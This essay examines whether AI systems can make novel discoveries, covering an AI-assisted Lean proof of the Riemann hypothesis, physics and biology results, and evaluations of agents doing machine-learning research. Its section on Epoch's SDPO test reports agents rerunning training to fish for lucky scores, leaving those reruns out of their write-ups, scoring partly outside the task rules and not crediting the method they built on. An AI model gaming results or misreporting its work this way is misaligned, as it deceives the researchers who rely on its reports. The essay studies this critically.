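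These examples are biased because people don't tell such stories about problems that are still open. Wu noticed that the Whitehead conjecture, another well-known problem, remained open after the October release. Bloom began listing Erdős problems in 2023 partly in the hope that modern methods would resolve the obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems" to mark the limits of human knowledge. Problems that remain unsolved after several generations of models could also mark the limits of AI. Experts could help by saying in advance which ones they think need a new concept.

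## The Riemann hypothesis: who supplied the new ideas

The Riemann hypothesis is close to a test that people named in advance. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that for three decades people mentioned it more often than any other mathematical result as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the proof, users of a forecasting site still expected it in about 2035. Howlett (2026) reported in May, in *Why no one is trying to solve math’s greatest mystery*, that few people were looking for a proof. The case is unusually easy to study because Levent Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude and has described who did what.

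The hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a simple version. If each whole number x were prime with probability 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm, there would be about 78,627 primes below a million. The actual number is 78,498, so the estimate is off by 129. The hypothesis is that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the limit, which for a million is 1,000. This is equivalent to the claim that the zeta function's zeros in the strip all lie on its centre line. The generalised hypothesis is the same claim about related functions, such as those that describe the primes ending in 7.

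### Forty-one days

The best-known result in OpenAI's release of 6 October ruled out zeros in part of the strip, and human experts soon worked through its proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alpöge learned more from a lesser result, which a stronger one had already made redundant. Its proof used a determinant, a single number calculated from a square table of numbers. Alpöge recognised the argument as a version of a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov published in 1969, with one important part missing.

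By 20 October Alpöge and Claude had settled on the sum over primes that they wanted to control. By 16 November, 41 days after OpenAI's release, they had a proof of the generalised hypothesis. On 20 November Alpöge published a four-page note and the proof, which was written entirely in Lean. The proof had 17 million lines in 175,187 files, which Williams thinks is probably more Lean code than people had ever written.

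The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. Since nobody could read it, they had to make sure it proved the right theorem. They put the standard statement of the hypothesis in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. They also ran several proof checkers written by different programmers. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

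### Stepanov's method and the missing multiplicity

Stepanov's method solves a simpler relative of the problem, which is about counting the solutions of equations on a clock. On a clock with seven hours, 6 + 3 is 2. The equation y² = x³ + x + 1 has four solutions there: y is 1 or 6 when x is 0, and 2 or 5 when x is 2. We would expect about seven, because each of the seven values of x gives one value of y on average. The counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis says that on a clock with p hours, where p is prime, the number of solutions to an equation like this one differs from p by at most 2√p. Here the difference is 3, and the limit is about 5.3. André Weil proved this kind of statement in the 1940s with sophisticated geometry, and Stepanov later found an elementary proof for a large family of equations.

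Stepanov used the fact that a polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, which is the highest power in it, even when repeated zeros are counted more than once. For example, x² − 6x + 9 is (x − 3)², so 3 is a zero with multiplicity 2 and counts twice. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a zero of high multiplicity at every solution he wanted to count. If its degree is 1,000 and each solution is a zero with multiplicity 10, there can be at most 100 solutions, compared with 1,000 if each had multiplicity 1.

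Stepanov used a polynomial's slope to give it such zeros. For example, (x − 3)² and its slope are both zero at 3, so 3 is a double zero. If a polynomial, its slope and the slope of its slope are all zero at a point, the multiplicity there is at least 3, and so on. Number theorists have long treated whole numbers as if they were polynomials, with primes in place of points. Since 50 = 2 × 5 × 5, it has something like a double zero at the prime 5. But a whole number has no slope, so nobody knew how to repeat Stepanov's construction for the primes. Alpöge compares the difficulty to "differentiating whole numbers" in the passage that Mowshowitz reproduces.

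The new proof uses a long chain of theta lifts to imitate multiplicity. A theta lift is a standard way to turn one automorphic form, a highly symmetric function, into another with a different group of symmetries. Each lift has the same effect as one extra unit of multiplicity. A sum over numbers up to X needs about √X lifts, so a sum up to a million needs about 1,000.

An illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), explains how this leads to the theorem. A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave of height roughly x^0.6 to the sum over primes, while waves from zeros on the centre line reach only about x^0.5. The chains of lifts, together with other tools from number theory, show that certain combinations of such sums never rise much above x^0.5 in some very long stretches. A stretch that began at 10,000 would run to a million. A taller wave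 would have to rise above that level somewhere in a late enough stretch, so there are no zeros to the right of the centre line and, by symmetry, none to the left. Nearly all the difficulty is in bounding the sums, and the rest uses well-understood methods.

### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Alpöge says he was trying to combine two quite different ideas that already worked in a simpler "toy" problem. His timeline suggests that one was the determinant and the other was a short new proof of Weil's theorem, one that relies on whether certain sums are positive or negative. He then guided Claude to a situation in ordinary number theory that resembled the toy problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

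Of Claude's contributions, Alpöge singles out the length of the chain. He thinks Claude's suggestion of √X would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and says there were tens of comparable moments. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge credits Claude with the whole idea of the chain. But Alpöge writes that the ideas from the toy setting "led us to examine" chains of lifts, and he credits only the chain's length to Claude alone.

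| Ingredient | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| Bounding a count by using multiplicity | Stepanov, 1969 |
| A determinant argument without multiplicity | OpenAI's model, October 2026 |
| Seeing that this was Stepanov's method with a part missing | Alpöge |
| Combining the two ideas and choosing where to apply them | Alpöge |
| Using a chain of theta lifts in place of multiplicity | Alpöge and Claude |
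| A chain of √X lifts | Claude |
| Most of the technical work after that | Claude |

The table shows that asking whether the new ideas came from Alpöge or Claude is too simple, since another company's model supplied the starting point. The determinant was publicly available, but Alpöge was unusually well placed to see its value because as a student he had secretly planned to work on the Riemann hypothesis one day and had tried to learn every tool that might help.

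The √X suggestion is a natural first guess if each lift stands for one unit of multiplicity, because Stepanov's polynomials have zeros with a multiplicity of about √p. Alpöge adds, "what else could it be?" The surprising part is probably the number of lifts, since number theorists normally chain a few at most. A natural suggestion can still be surprising if it follows an analogy further than people would think sensible. OpenAI's model showed similar persistence with Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

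The evidence for all this is mainly one person's account, written within days of the proof. Alpöge works for Anthropic, and Maier notes that the announcement came a day after the company's stock-market debut, though Alpöge rejects the cynical explanation of the timing. His employer benefits if Claude gets the credit, but a mathematician who has just proved the Riemann hypothesis has an even stronger personal reason to claim the credit himself, so he is fairly credible when he gives it to Claude. A less obvious problem is that Claude compiled the timeline. Alpöge also says he is paraphrasing a summary Claude wrote for the parts he understands least. The transcripts of their conversations would be much better evidence.

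### Was human guidance essential?

Marcus writes that a brilliant mathematician drove the process for months and that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have done it alone. He quotes Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI for mathematics, as saying that Alpöge "made all the right (life) choices at the right time".

Marcus is right that Alpöge did far more than type in a request for a proof. Alpöge mentions all-nighters and a physical toll, so he was actively involved even when Claude was ahead. But Marcus also makes a stronger claim about what would have happened without Alpöge, which nobody has tested. The "months" are also doubtful. Alpöge and Claude had worked together for months on various problems, but the timeline for this proof covers less than six weeks.

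Kit Yates, a mathematician and broadcaster, sees the event very differently. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) suggests that the event may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37, and expects people to remember it as the moment AI overtook humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. The comparison suits the √X suggestion, which experts might well have dismissed, but it suits the whole proof less well because nobody told AlphaGo which part of the board to look at.

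Marcus also says that, as far as he has heard, the proof has introduced no new techniques or concepts. He wrote this two days after the release, when hardly anyone could have had time to find any. Alpöge had already described the Fourier-analytic ideas in the toy setting as new, and the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to explanations of "the new ideas in this proof". None of these judgements, including Alpöge's, comes from someone who had studied the whole argument.

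Specialists have begun that work. On 1 December the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in a Cambridge lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Accounts by people like Thorne, who know automorphic forms well, should eventually be a better guide to how original the proof is than Marcus's first reaction or Alpöge's.

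### A proof that nobody understands

*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in computer-checked mathematics, as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge had a version of the proof in ordinary prose, whose first theorem began by stating that a number other than 1/2 must be either more or less than 1/2. This version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he chose not to publish it.

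De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can understand and share. In the past, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true, and other mathematicians could then use those ideas. Readers could also check the argument for themselves. They accept that ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, and that formal proofs can be checked mechanically. But they think the flood of formal proofs from AI may make mathematicians reconsider what they want proofs for.

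They describe well what is missing, but "empty" is too strong. Yates points out that hundreds of earlier results assumed the hypothesis. Those results now hold unconditionally, whether or not anyone understands why the hypothesis is true. Their definition of proof also has the awkward consequence that if people came to understand Alpöge and Claude's argument in 2030, it would become a proof then without a single line changing. It seems simpler to say that a proof exists but no one can yet explain why the hypothesis is true.

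The explanation may take less time than the first version suggested. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a shorter proof of the same theorems. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) gives the new proof's length as about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a readable one. At one line a minute for 2,000 hours a year, someone would need about 142 years to read the 17 million lines of the original and two and a half years to read the readable edition. Most of the original's length therefore had little to do with the difficulty of the ideas.

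Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, is also writing a guide in the style of an ordinary mathematics paper. The 265-page version of 22 November derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and some estimates for related functions, but the inequality still depends on thirteen assumptions that the guide does not prove. Rubinstein relies on the Lean proof for some of what is missing. Claude and two other AI systems helped him write the guide, so AI is helping to explain the proof as well as to shorten it.

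Aaronson thinks mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which will probably take years. Terence Tao had argued in the summer that mathematicians should give less credit for being first and more for digesting proofs. McBurnett quotes Tao's view that the most valuable stage comes when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Until mathematicians have digested this proof, nobody can say with much confidence how new its ideas are.

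### Why new ideas and autonomy came apart

The case is the best candidate so far for an AI system helping to cross a *conceptual gap*. Stepanov's method needed a notion of multiplicity that number theory did not have, and Alpöge and Claude found something that serves that purpose. They built it from old parts, such as theta lifts, which have been around for decades. A specialist might call the chain a clever use of known tools, but the same is true of building negative numbers from pairs of counting numbers. In both cases people also knew beforehand what the new object had to do. Stepanov's work and Alpöge's reading of the determinant had already established that the problem needed multiplicity, so Claude did not have to discover that.

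The proof is therefore fairly strong evidence that models can do more than apply standard methods, at least when a person has identified what is missing. It is weaker evidence that they can identify a missing concept on their own.

Autonomy is a separate matter, since it depends on who chooses the problem, who does the work and who judges the result. Alpöge chose the problem and the approach. Lean checked the finished proof, but before then Alpöge seems to have done most of the judging of whether the approach was worth continuing. Claude did much of the work, and it worked more independently as the project went on. Alpöge admits that he knows little about the more advanced automorphic forms that the argument came to need, so he could hardly have corrected Claude's mistakes there, and by the end most corrections came from checking the work in Lean.

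OpenAI's October results show nearly the opposite pattern. Most needed very little human help once OpenAI had chosen the problems, but mathematicians mostly saw new combinations of known ideas in them. The Riemann proof may contain a more original idea, but it needed more human direction. A system can thus contribute something new without being able to run a research project, or run a small project without contributing much that is new. This is a problem for the ceiling argument, in which autonomy is limited because systems fail when faced with novelty. In the Riemann case, the most important human contribution was deciding where to look, and Claude needed that help even though it could do very original work once it was looking in the right place.

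Models may also be poor at judging when a famous problem has become solvable. Mowshowitz describes a forecast in which Claude, unaware of the proof, gave a 0.05% chance that the hypothesis would be proved within 40 days and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Human forecasters were also far too pessimistic. But a system that chose its projects by such estimates would not have attempted the Riemann hypothesis, even though it could have supplied much of the proof.

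Anthropic could measure how much Alpöge's direction mattered by giving the same version of Claude the papers from OpenAI's release and asking it to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude would have no access to anything published after early October. If it failed, researchers could add Alpöge's choices one at a time, starting with the observation that the determinant was Stepanov's method without multiplicity, and see which one enabled Claude to find a proof.

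## Discovery in the natural sciences

Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis without measuring anything, but most natural science depends on measurement. A biologist who wants to know whether one protein binds to another has to make both and test them, and a proof checker such as Lean can't replace that experiment. If novelty is what limits AI, models should fail at new questions in physics and biology even when the answers are easy to check. If checking is the limit, they should do well on questions that a calculation can settle and worse on those that only a laboratory can.

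### Fifty unpublished calculations

Theoretical physics is the part of natural science closest to mathematics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less without AI. Five AI agents tried all the problems without hints, and their final numbers were compared with the experts' answers. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right with web search, at an average cost of under $3 a problem, and 46 without it. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 under both conditions. An agent built on the open-weight model GLM 5.3 got 21 with web search and 26 without it. Each agent tried each problem only once under each condition, so small differences mean little. Even a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate of about 90%.

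Chandra and colleagues at first marked Astra wrong on several other problems, but each time the expert's solution turned out to have a subtle error. An answer key is therefore a weaker check than Lean, and it becomes less useful as models become more capable than the people who write it.

Many of the problems are variations on published work. In one, the task is to calculate a quantity from black-hole physics in four-dimensional spacetime, which an earlier paper had calculated in five dimensions. The solver has to adapt the paper's equations and then write a program that handles the points where they break down. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to solve the problem. Astra and Opus 5.5 adapted the formulas correctly, while two weaker agents, built on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional versions unchanged.

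In every case, an expert had chosen the problem, turned it into a calculation and made sure it had an answer. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, because known techniques are enough to solve them. They also advised contributors to publish important results instead of submitting them, so the test can't show whether an agent could make a breakthrough. They know of no notable breakthrough by an autonomous agent in theoretical physics.

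In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, agents are not good at dropping a problem that proves too hard and finding a simpler one that is just as interesting. When asked for new problems, agents dwell on details that physicists may find dull. The group admits that it cannot quantify these impressions, but they fit the Riemann case, in which Alpöge decided where to look.

### Proteins that bind

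A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. A small protein that binds tightly to a chosen target can block it, so such binders are useful starting points for drugs. Biologists usually design them with specialised models such as RFdiffusion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November, reports that the company's general-purpose models can design proteins using reasoning and code.

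凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) describes how GPT-6.2 designed protein binders for a target called IL-7Rα. The model proposed two ways a binder might fit the target, then wrote programs to search for shapes and amino acids that would support them. In the main experiment, it designed binders for five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. A protein company called Onava tested 322 designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound their targets.

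oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports 18 hits for the target IL-17A and only one for TrkA. If Onava tested about the same number of designs for each target, the success rate ranged from about 28% to under 2%, so the average of 10.9% is a poor guide to the rate for a sixth target.

The original paper on RFdiffusion reported a success rate of 19%. The two studies did not use all the same targets, so the comparison is rough, but GPT-6.2 doesn't seem to have beaten the specialised model. An unreleased OpenAI model beat RFdiffusion by 43.7% to 27.8% on a benchmark for building proteins around a fixed piece, though those designs have been checked only by computer.

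The models did much better when they changed proteins that already worked. They redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound their target. In a similar test on fragments of five medical antibodies, 179 of 272 (66%) still bound. The drop from about 70% to 11% for new binders fits the idea that models get worse as they move away from known examples, but it would also happen if distance did not matter, because an antibody that already binds can keep binding after many changes, whereas a model designing a new binder has to get everything right.

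An 11% success rate is useful when a laboratory can reject the failures. If each design succeeded independently at that rate, testing 20 of them would give about a 90% chance of at least one binder. A drug must also be stable, safe and active in the body, and not bind to other proteins. Tests for these properties come later and usually take longer.

OpenAI's models had not seen these binders before, but here too people posed the question, by choosing the targets and defining success. The same was true in August, when Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview produced binders for 14 of 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) explains that Claude ran existing open-source design models, with up to $10,000 of computing per target. The result is therefore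 better evidence that Claude can manage a design project than that it can design a protein itself. Collins, who calls molecular biology "hypernormal", would probably expect both companies' results.

### An unexplained pattern in viral DNA

On 23 September Anthropic announced a discovery in which the agents had more influence over the research question. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude made the discovery with "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists. About 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, for a total of about 20,000 agent-hours, or about as many hours as a person works in ten years.

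Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes the search. The agents began with over 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 candidate systems, narrowed these to 20, and wrote reports on those. One system, which Anthropic calls ART, came from viruses that infect bacteria. Its enzyme gene sits next to a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats, in units of about 200 DNA letters. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but Anthropic says Claude appears to have been the first to notice the repeats and the partner gene.

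ART's layout resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. CRISPR's repeats separate short sequences that guide its enzyme to the right stretch of DNA. Human scientists tested whether ART's repeats do anything, using a virus that attacks *Staphylococcus* bacteria. During infection, distinct short RNA copies of the repeats appeared. This suggests the repeats have a function, but nobody knows what it is, and nobody has shown that ART can edit genes.

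Outside biologists were interested but cautious. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing". Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said the results were preliminary and did not explain what was happening. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin thought such systems did "grunt work" very well when specialists directed them, and pointed out that four of the paper's six authors were senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London saw a real change, because an agent had judged for itself what mattered in the data, but he added that most of the work is in getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge.

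The history of CRISPR supports Sudre's last point. Biologists noticed its repeats in 1987, showed in 2007 that they belong to an immune system, and turned that system into a gene-editing tool in 2012. The agents' discovery corresponds to the 1987 step, but it was easier in one way because the agents had CRISPR as an example of why a row of repeats might matter. The pattern was probably *unseen*, but recognising it didn't require crossing a *conceptual gap*. Working out what ART does may require a new idea.

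The pattern may have been seen before. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says that his unpublished work describes "essentially the same finding". He had used Claude extensively and kept drafts and analyses on a private account. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he can't prove that it did. He thinks the search more likely relied on much more human direction and earlier knowledge than Anthropic suggests. Outsiders can't compare the two findings until his work is published.

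This dispute, like the one over the Navier–Stokes equations, affects what the discovery shows about AI. Anthropic says its people supplied only the first prompt and the later laboratory work. If the prompt was as broad as that suggests, the agents found a question that biologists now want to answer. If it pointed them towards unusual DNA beside reverse transcriptases, people had already done much of the finding. Anthropic could help to settle this by publishing the prompt and its reports on the other 19 systems, which would also let biologists judge how often the agents chose systems worth studying.

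### Two less flattering evaluations

Published successes are a biased sample, because companies rarely announce searches that found nothing. Evaluations with a fixed set of tasks avoid this bias. Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, asked specialists to break real research projects into the kinds of reasoning they need, and wrote 1,125 questions about them. The best scores were 60% in chemistry and physics, 71% in biology and 75% in materials science. GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA, a more conventional science test.

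Song and colleagues also ran eight whole projects. In each, a model proposed hypotheses, a computer program or simulator tested them, and the model used the results to propose better ones. Models' scores on the questions did not reliably predict their success in the projects.

In one project, models had to find the most polarisable of 1.37 million compounds built around a metal atom. No model was good at answering questions about such compounds, yet GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found the best one within 100 suggestions. A hundred random guesses would have had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. The models identified from the results which changes helped, even though they could not reliably predict a given compound's properties.

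Models were better at answering questions about how to make a molecule than at planning the whole process. GPT-5 correctly answered 85% of questions about working backwards from a molecule to simpler ingredients. But when models had to plan a complete route, they often proposed invalid molecules or reactions, and they did no better than older specialised software. The best of them at this task was GPT-4o, which was already old. A model that gets each step right 85% of the time would get a whole five-step route right only 44% of the time, if its errors are independent.

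In a third project, models looked for equations that describe how a system changes over time. They beat PySR, a standard program for this task, with an especially clear lead on out-of-distribution data. Here, "out-of-distribution" means unlike the data used to find the equation, not unlike the models' training text. Still, a model that finds the right equation can extrapolate well, as a physicist can, because the equation also holds outside the data used to find it.

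Song and colleagues found that the leading models tended to fail on the same questions, and suspected that similar training data had brought them all close to a plateau. That explanation would support premise 2 of the ceiling argument, but the models might fail together for other reasons. For example, some of the questions are also too hard for human experts without tools.

Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a study by N.M. Anoop Krishnan, Kevin Jablonka and colleagues of how agents reached their answers in chemistry tasks, such as identifying the substances in an unknown solution. The agents could use tools that simulated experiments or, in some cases, ran real equipment. In 68% of 619 tasks they ignored evidence at least once, and in 53% they made claims without any evidence. They successfully used contradictory evidence to change their output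 only 26% of the time.

The 68% figure may sound worse than it is, because long tasks offer many chances to slip. An agent that ignored evidence at 5.5% of steps would do so at least once in about 68% of 20-step tasks. The 26% figure is more worrying, since a scientist who rarely learns from contrary results will waste many experiments. But chemistry students routinely identify unknown substances using textbook methods, so if agents ignore evidence even on that task, the cause is probably not distance from their training data.

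Both evaluations used models that are now old. The newest models in Song and colleagues' study date from 2025. The chemistry study came out in April 2026 and used three language models, none of which was a reasoning model. Neither study tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so their scores are weak evidence about what models can do in December 2026. Astra's results in theoretical physics make a general plateau doubtful, although those problems involved no experiments. The EurekaBench results from October suggest that models' difficulty with learning from experiments may have lasted longer.

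### Obstacles that have nothing to do with novelty

Experiments are slow. A project that needs 50 rounds of guessing and revising takes a little over eight hours if a computer can test each guess in ten minutes, but almost two years if each test takes two weeks in a laboratory. Thinking faster hardly helps in the second case. A laboratory can test hundreds of designs side by side, as Onava did, but not when the choice of each experiment depends on the result of the last.

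Much of the delay in laboratory work can come from how the work is organised. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes a chemical analysis that Claude wrote up within 25 minutes. A chemist needs only 30 minutes to an hour for such a sample, but the laboratory's own report had arrived four days after the first measurement, so most of that time must have been spent on something other than analysis.

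Slow experiments also limit reinforcement learning. A model can practise on millions of proofs checked by Lean, but nobody can grow millions of cell cultures to give it feedback. A model may therefore be worse at biology than at mathematics simply because it has had less practice with reliable feedback.

Measurements can also mislead. If a test wrongly reported binding for 1% of the proteins that don't bind, it would produce about three false hits in 322 designs. That would matter little for the 18 hits on IL-17A, but the single hit on TrkA would be hard to trust without repeating the test. Anthropic warns that agents using public databases may treat partial genomes as complete, unintentionally mix records from two databases, or miss relevant records because of inconsistent labels. These errors may be mistaken for a lack of insight.

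Poor measurements also make it harder to judge agents. A good scientist sometimes ignores a result because the instrument was probably faulty, so anyone who scores agents on whether they ignore evidence has to know whether that evidence was reliable.

Some laboratory knowledge is tacit, meaning that the people who have it haven't written it down and perhaps couldn't. In the early 1970s, Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded from published descriptions alone, and those that did succeed had been in touch with people who had already built one. A language model that had read every description would presumably have failed too, but trained physicists also failed when they had only the descriptions, and the laser was no longer a new idea. People did the bench work for both ART and OpenAI's proteins, so neither result shows how far a model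 could get without tacit knowledge.

### Telling them apart from failure under novelty

Any of these obstacles can make a model look as if it can't cope with something new. To find the real cause, researchers would have to change one condition at a time:

| Suspected cause | What to change | What would support the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Slow experiments | Replace the laboratory with a fast, accurate simulator | The model succeeds after enough rounds |
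| Poor measurements | Supply clean data for the same question | The model reaches the right conclusion |
| Tacit knowledge | Let a skilled technician carry out the model's plan | The plan works |
| Novelty | Pose a familiar question with the same delays, data and bench work | The model succeeds on the familiar question and still fails on the new one |

The comparison in the last row is easiest to make in theoretical work, which involves no delays or instruments. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 63 problems whose answers are published results in physics and 43 about what would follow if the theoretical conditions were different. The models solved between 49% and 68% of the problems with published answers and, without outside sources, between 19% and 74% of the altered ones.

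From these ranges, the model that solved 19% of the altered problems must have solved at least 49% of the published ones, so it did much worse when the conditions changed. The model that solved 74% of the altered problems did better on them than on the published ones, of which it can have solved at most 68%. Altered conditions evidently don't make every model fail, though the two sets may differ in difficulty for other reasons, and Zhang and colleagues still found conceptual errors and missing arguments when models had tools.

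Biologists could make a similar comparison by having a language model design binders for some protein targets that resemble proteins with many known binders and others that don't. They could test the same number of designs for each target with the same method. Some targets are harder to bind regardless of what the designer knows, so a specialised model and a human expert should design binders for the same targets. If the language model's success rate fell much further than theirs on the unfamiliar targets, novelty would be the likely cause.

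## AI research: inventing methods and choosing experiments

Machine-learning research avoids most of the obstacles that slow biology down. An experiment usually involves training and testing a model, which takes minutes to days, needs no lab work and produces a numerical score. But the research questions can be very open, such as how a model should learn from its mistakes. If agents can run the experiments and still don't find a good answer, slow lab work can't explain the failure.

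### An attempt to reinvent a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a task in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to match a human invention they had never seen. Each agent started with a strong existing method of post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text, and had to develop a new method that worked better. It had 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one graphics processor) and no internet access.

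Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which human researchers had published in January 2026. In ordinary reinforcement learning, when a model's program fails a test, the training signal records only the failure. SDPO also gives the model feedback, such as the error message, and trains it so that its predictions without the feedback move closer to those it makes with the feedback. Distillation, in which one model learns to copy another's predictions, was already familiar, so SDPO looks more like a recombination of existing ideas than a new concept.

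Epoch measured success as a share of SDPO's gain:

share = (agent's score − old method's score) / (SDPO's score − old method's score)

For example, if the old method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent that reached 51.5 would have achieved 15% of the gain. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and part of its score came from outside the rules of the task. After Epoch corrected for both, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is barely distinguishable from zero (Owen 2026, full report).

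When the two models stopped making progress, they reran nearly identical training many times. Scores vary by chance, so the best of several runs can make a useless method look effective. If the scores in the example had a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs would average about 1.5 points above the true level, which would look like a gain 15% as large as SDPO's. Both models' reasoning shows that they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own at all.

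Both write-ups also gave long descriptions of mechanisms that had very little effect, and barely acknowledged the published work they built on. Owen and Bye point out that a person would have to check all the research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

Epoch then tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of all by building on a partial version of SDPO. It didn't name the method when presenting its work, but it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Its score therefore reflects both memory and skill, in unknown proportions. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. Neither model fully matched the original paper.

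Fable 5's result is the most informative because Epoch also gave the model the text of the SDPO paper in another run, and it still fell short of the paper's score. Lacking the paper's idea therefore can't fully explain the model's failure, although this doesn't show that the model could have come up with the idea itself.

The test also has no human comparison under the same conditions. Epoch chose SDPO because it worked, and many researchers who set out to beat a strong method with 3,000 GPU-hours would presumably fail too. The 15% is a share of one successful paper's gain, which is larger than the gain a typical researcher would have achieved.

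### Two papers that the original authors rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents more freedom. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has shifted, which is itself a question about out-of-distribution cases. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 worth of model use, rented GPUs and the open web. Authors of the original papers then reviewed the results as if for the conference:

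| Criterion | Personas paper | Data-shift paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The reviewers objected mostly to how the agents had reasoned from their evidence, and neither gave originality the lowest score. In the personas paper, the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied, and its training dataset was small and poorly justified. In the other paper, the agent had tried a few signals inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap" and also thought the paper added little to existing work. Both reviewers found the writing nearly impossible to understand.

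The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix one bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer prose, but they did none of the research. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The agents also began with sensible ideas, which both reviewers said resembled their own early approaches. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them after the first disappointing result. If a good idea has a 30% chance of showing a clear benefit in a small test, an agent that drops every idea after one disappointing test will discard 70% of the good ones. These agents tried their most ambitious ideas first, so they also dropped those first. The agent on the data-shift question rejected six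 approaches in 14 hours and never changed direction again, although it had about 110 hours left before the original deadline.

The agents had to consult AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One reviewing tool was much more lenient than the others, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. Both spent less than half of their model budget.

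Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-shift experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. Sol spent its whole model budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, leaving little for testing the best one properly. It did use a dataset with a real shift instead of an artificial one, but again contributed nothing new.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, so they may have been harsher than a stranger would be. Some of the study's leaders also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. And the agents had to produce a paper, which made a weak negative result more attractive than admitting that they had found nothing. These are reasons to distrust small differences in the scores, but the reviewers' specific criticisms don't depend on who wrote the papers. The AI reviewers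 also made many of the same criticisms, which is evidence against simple prejudice.

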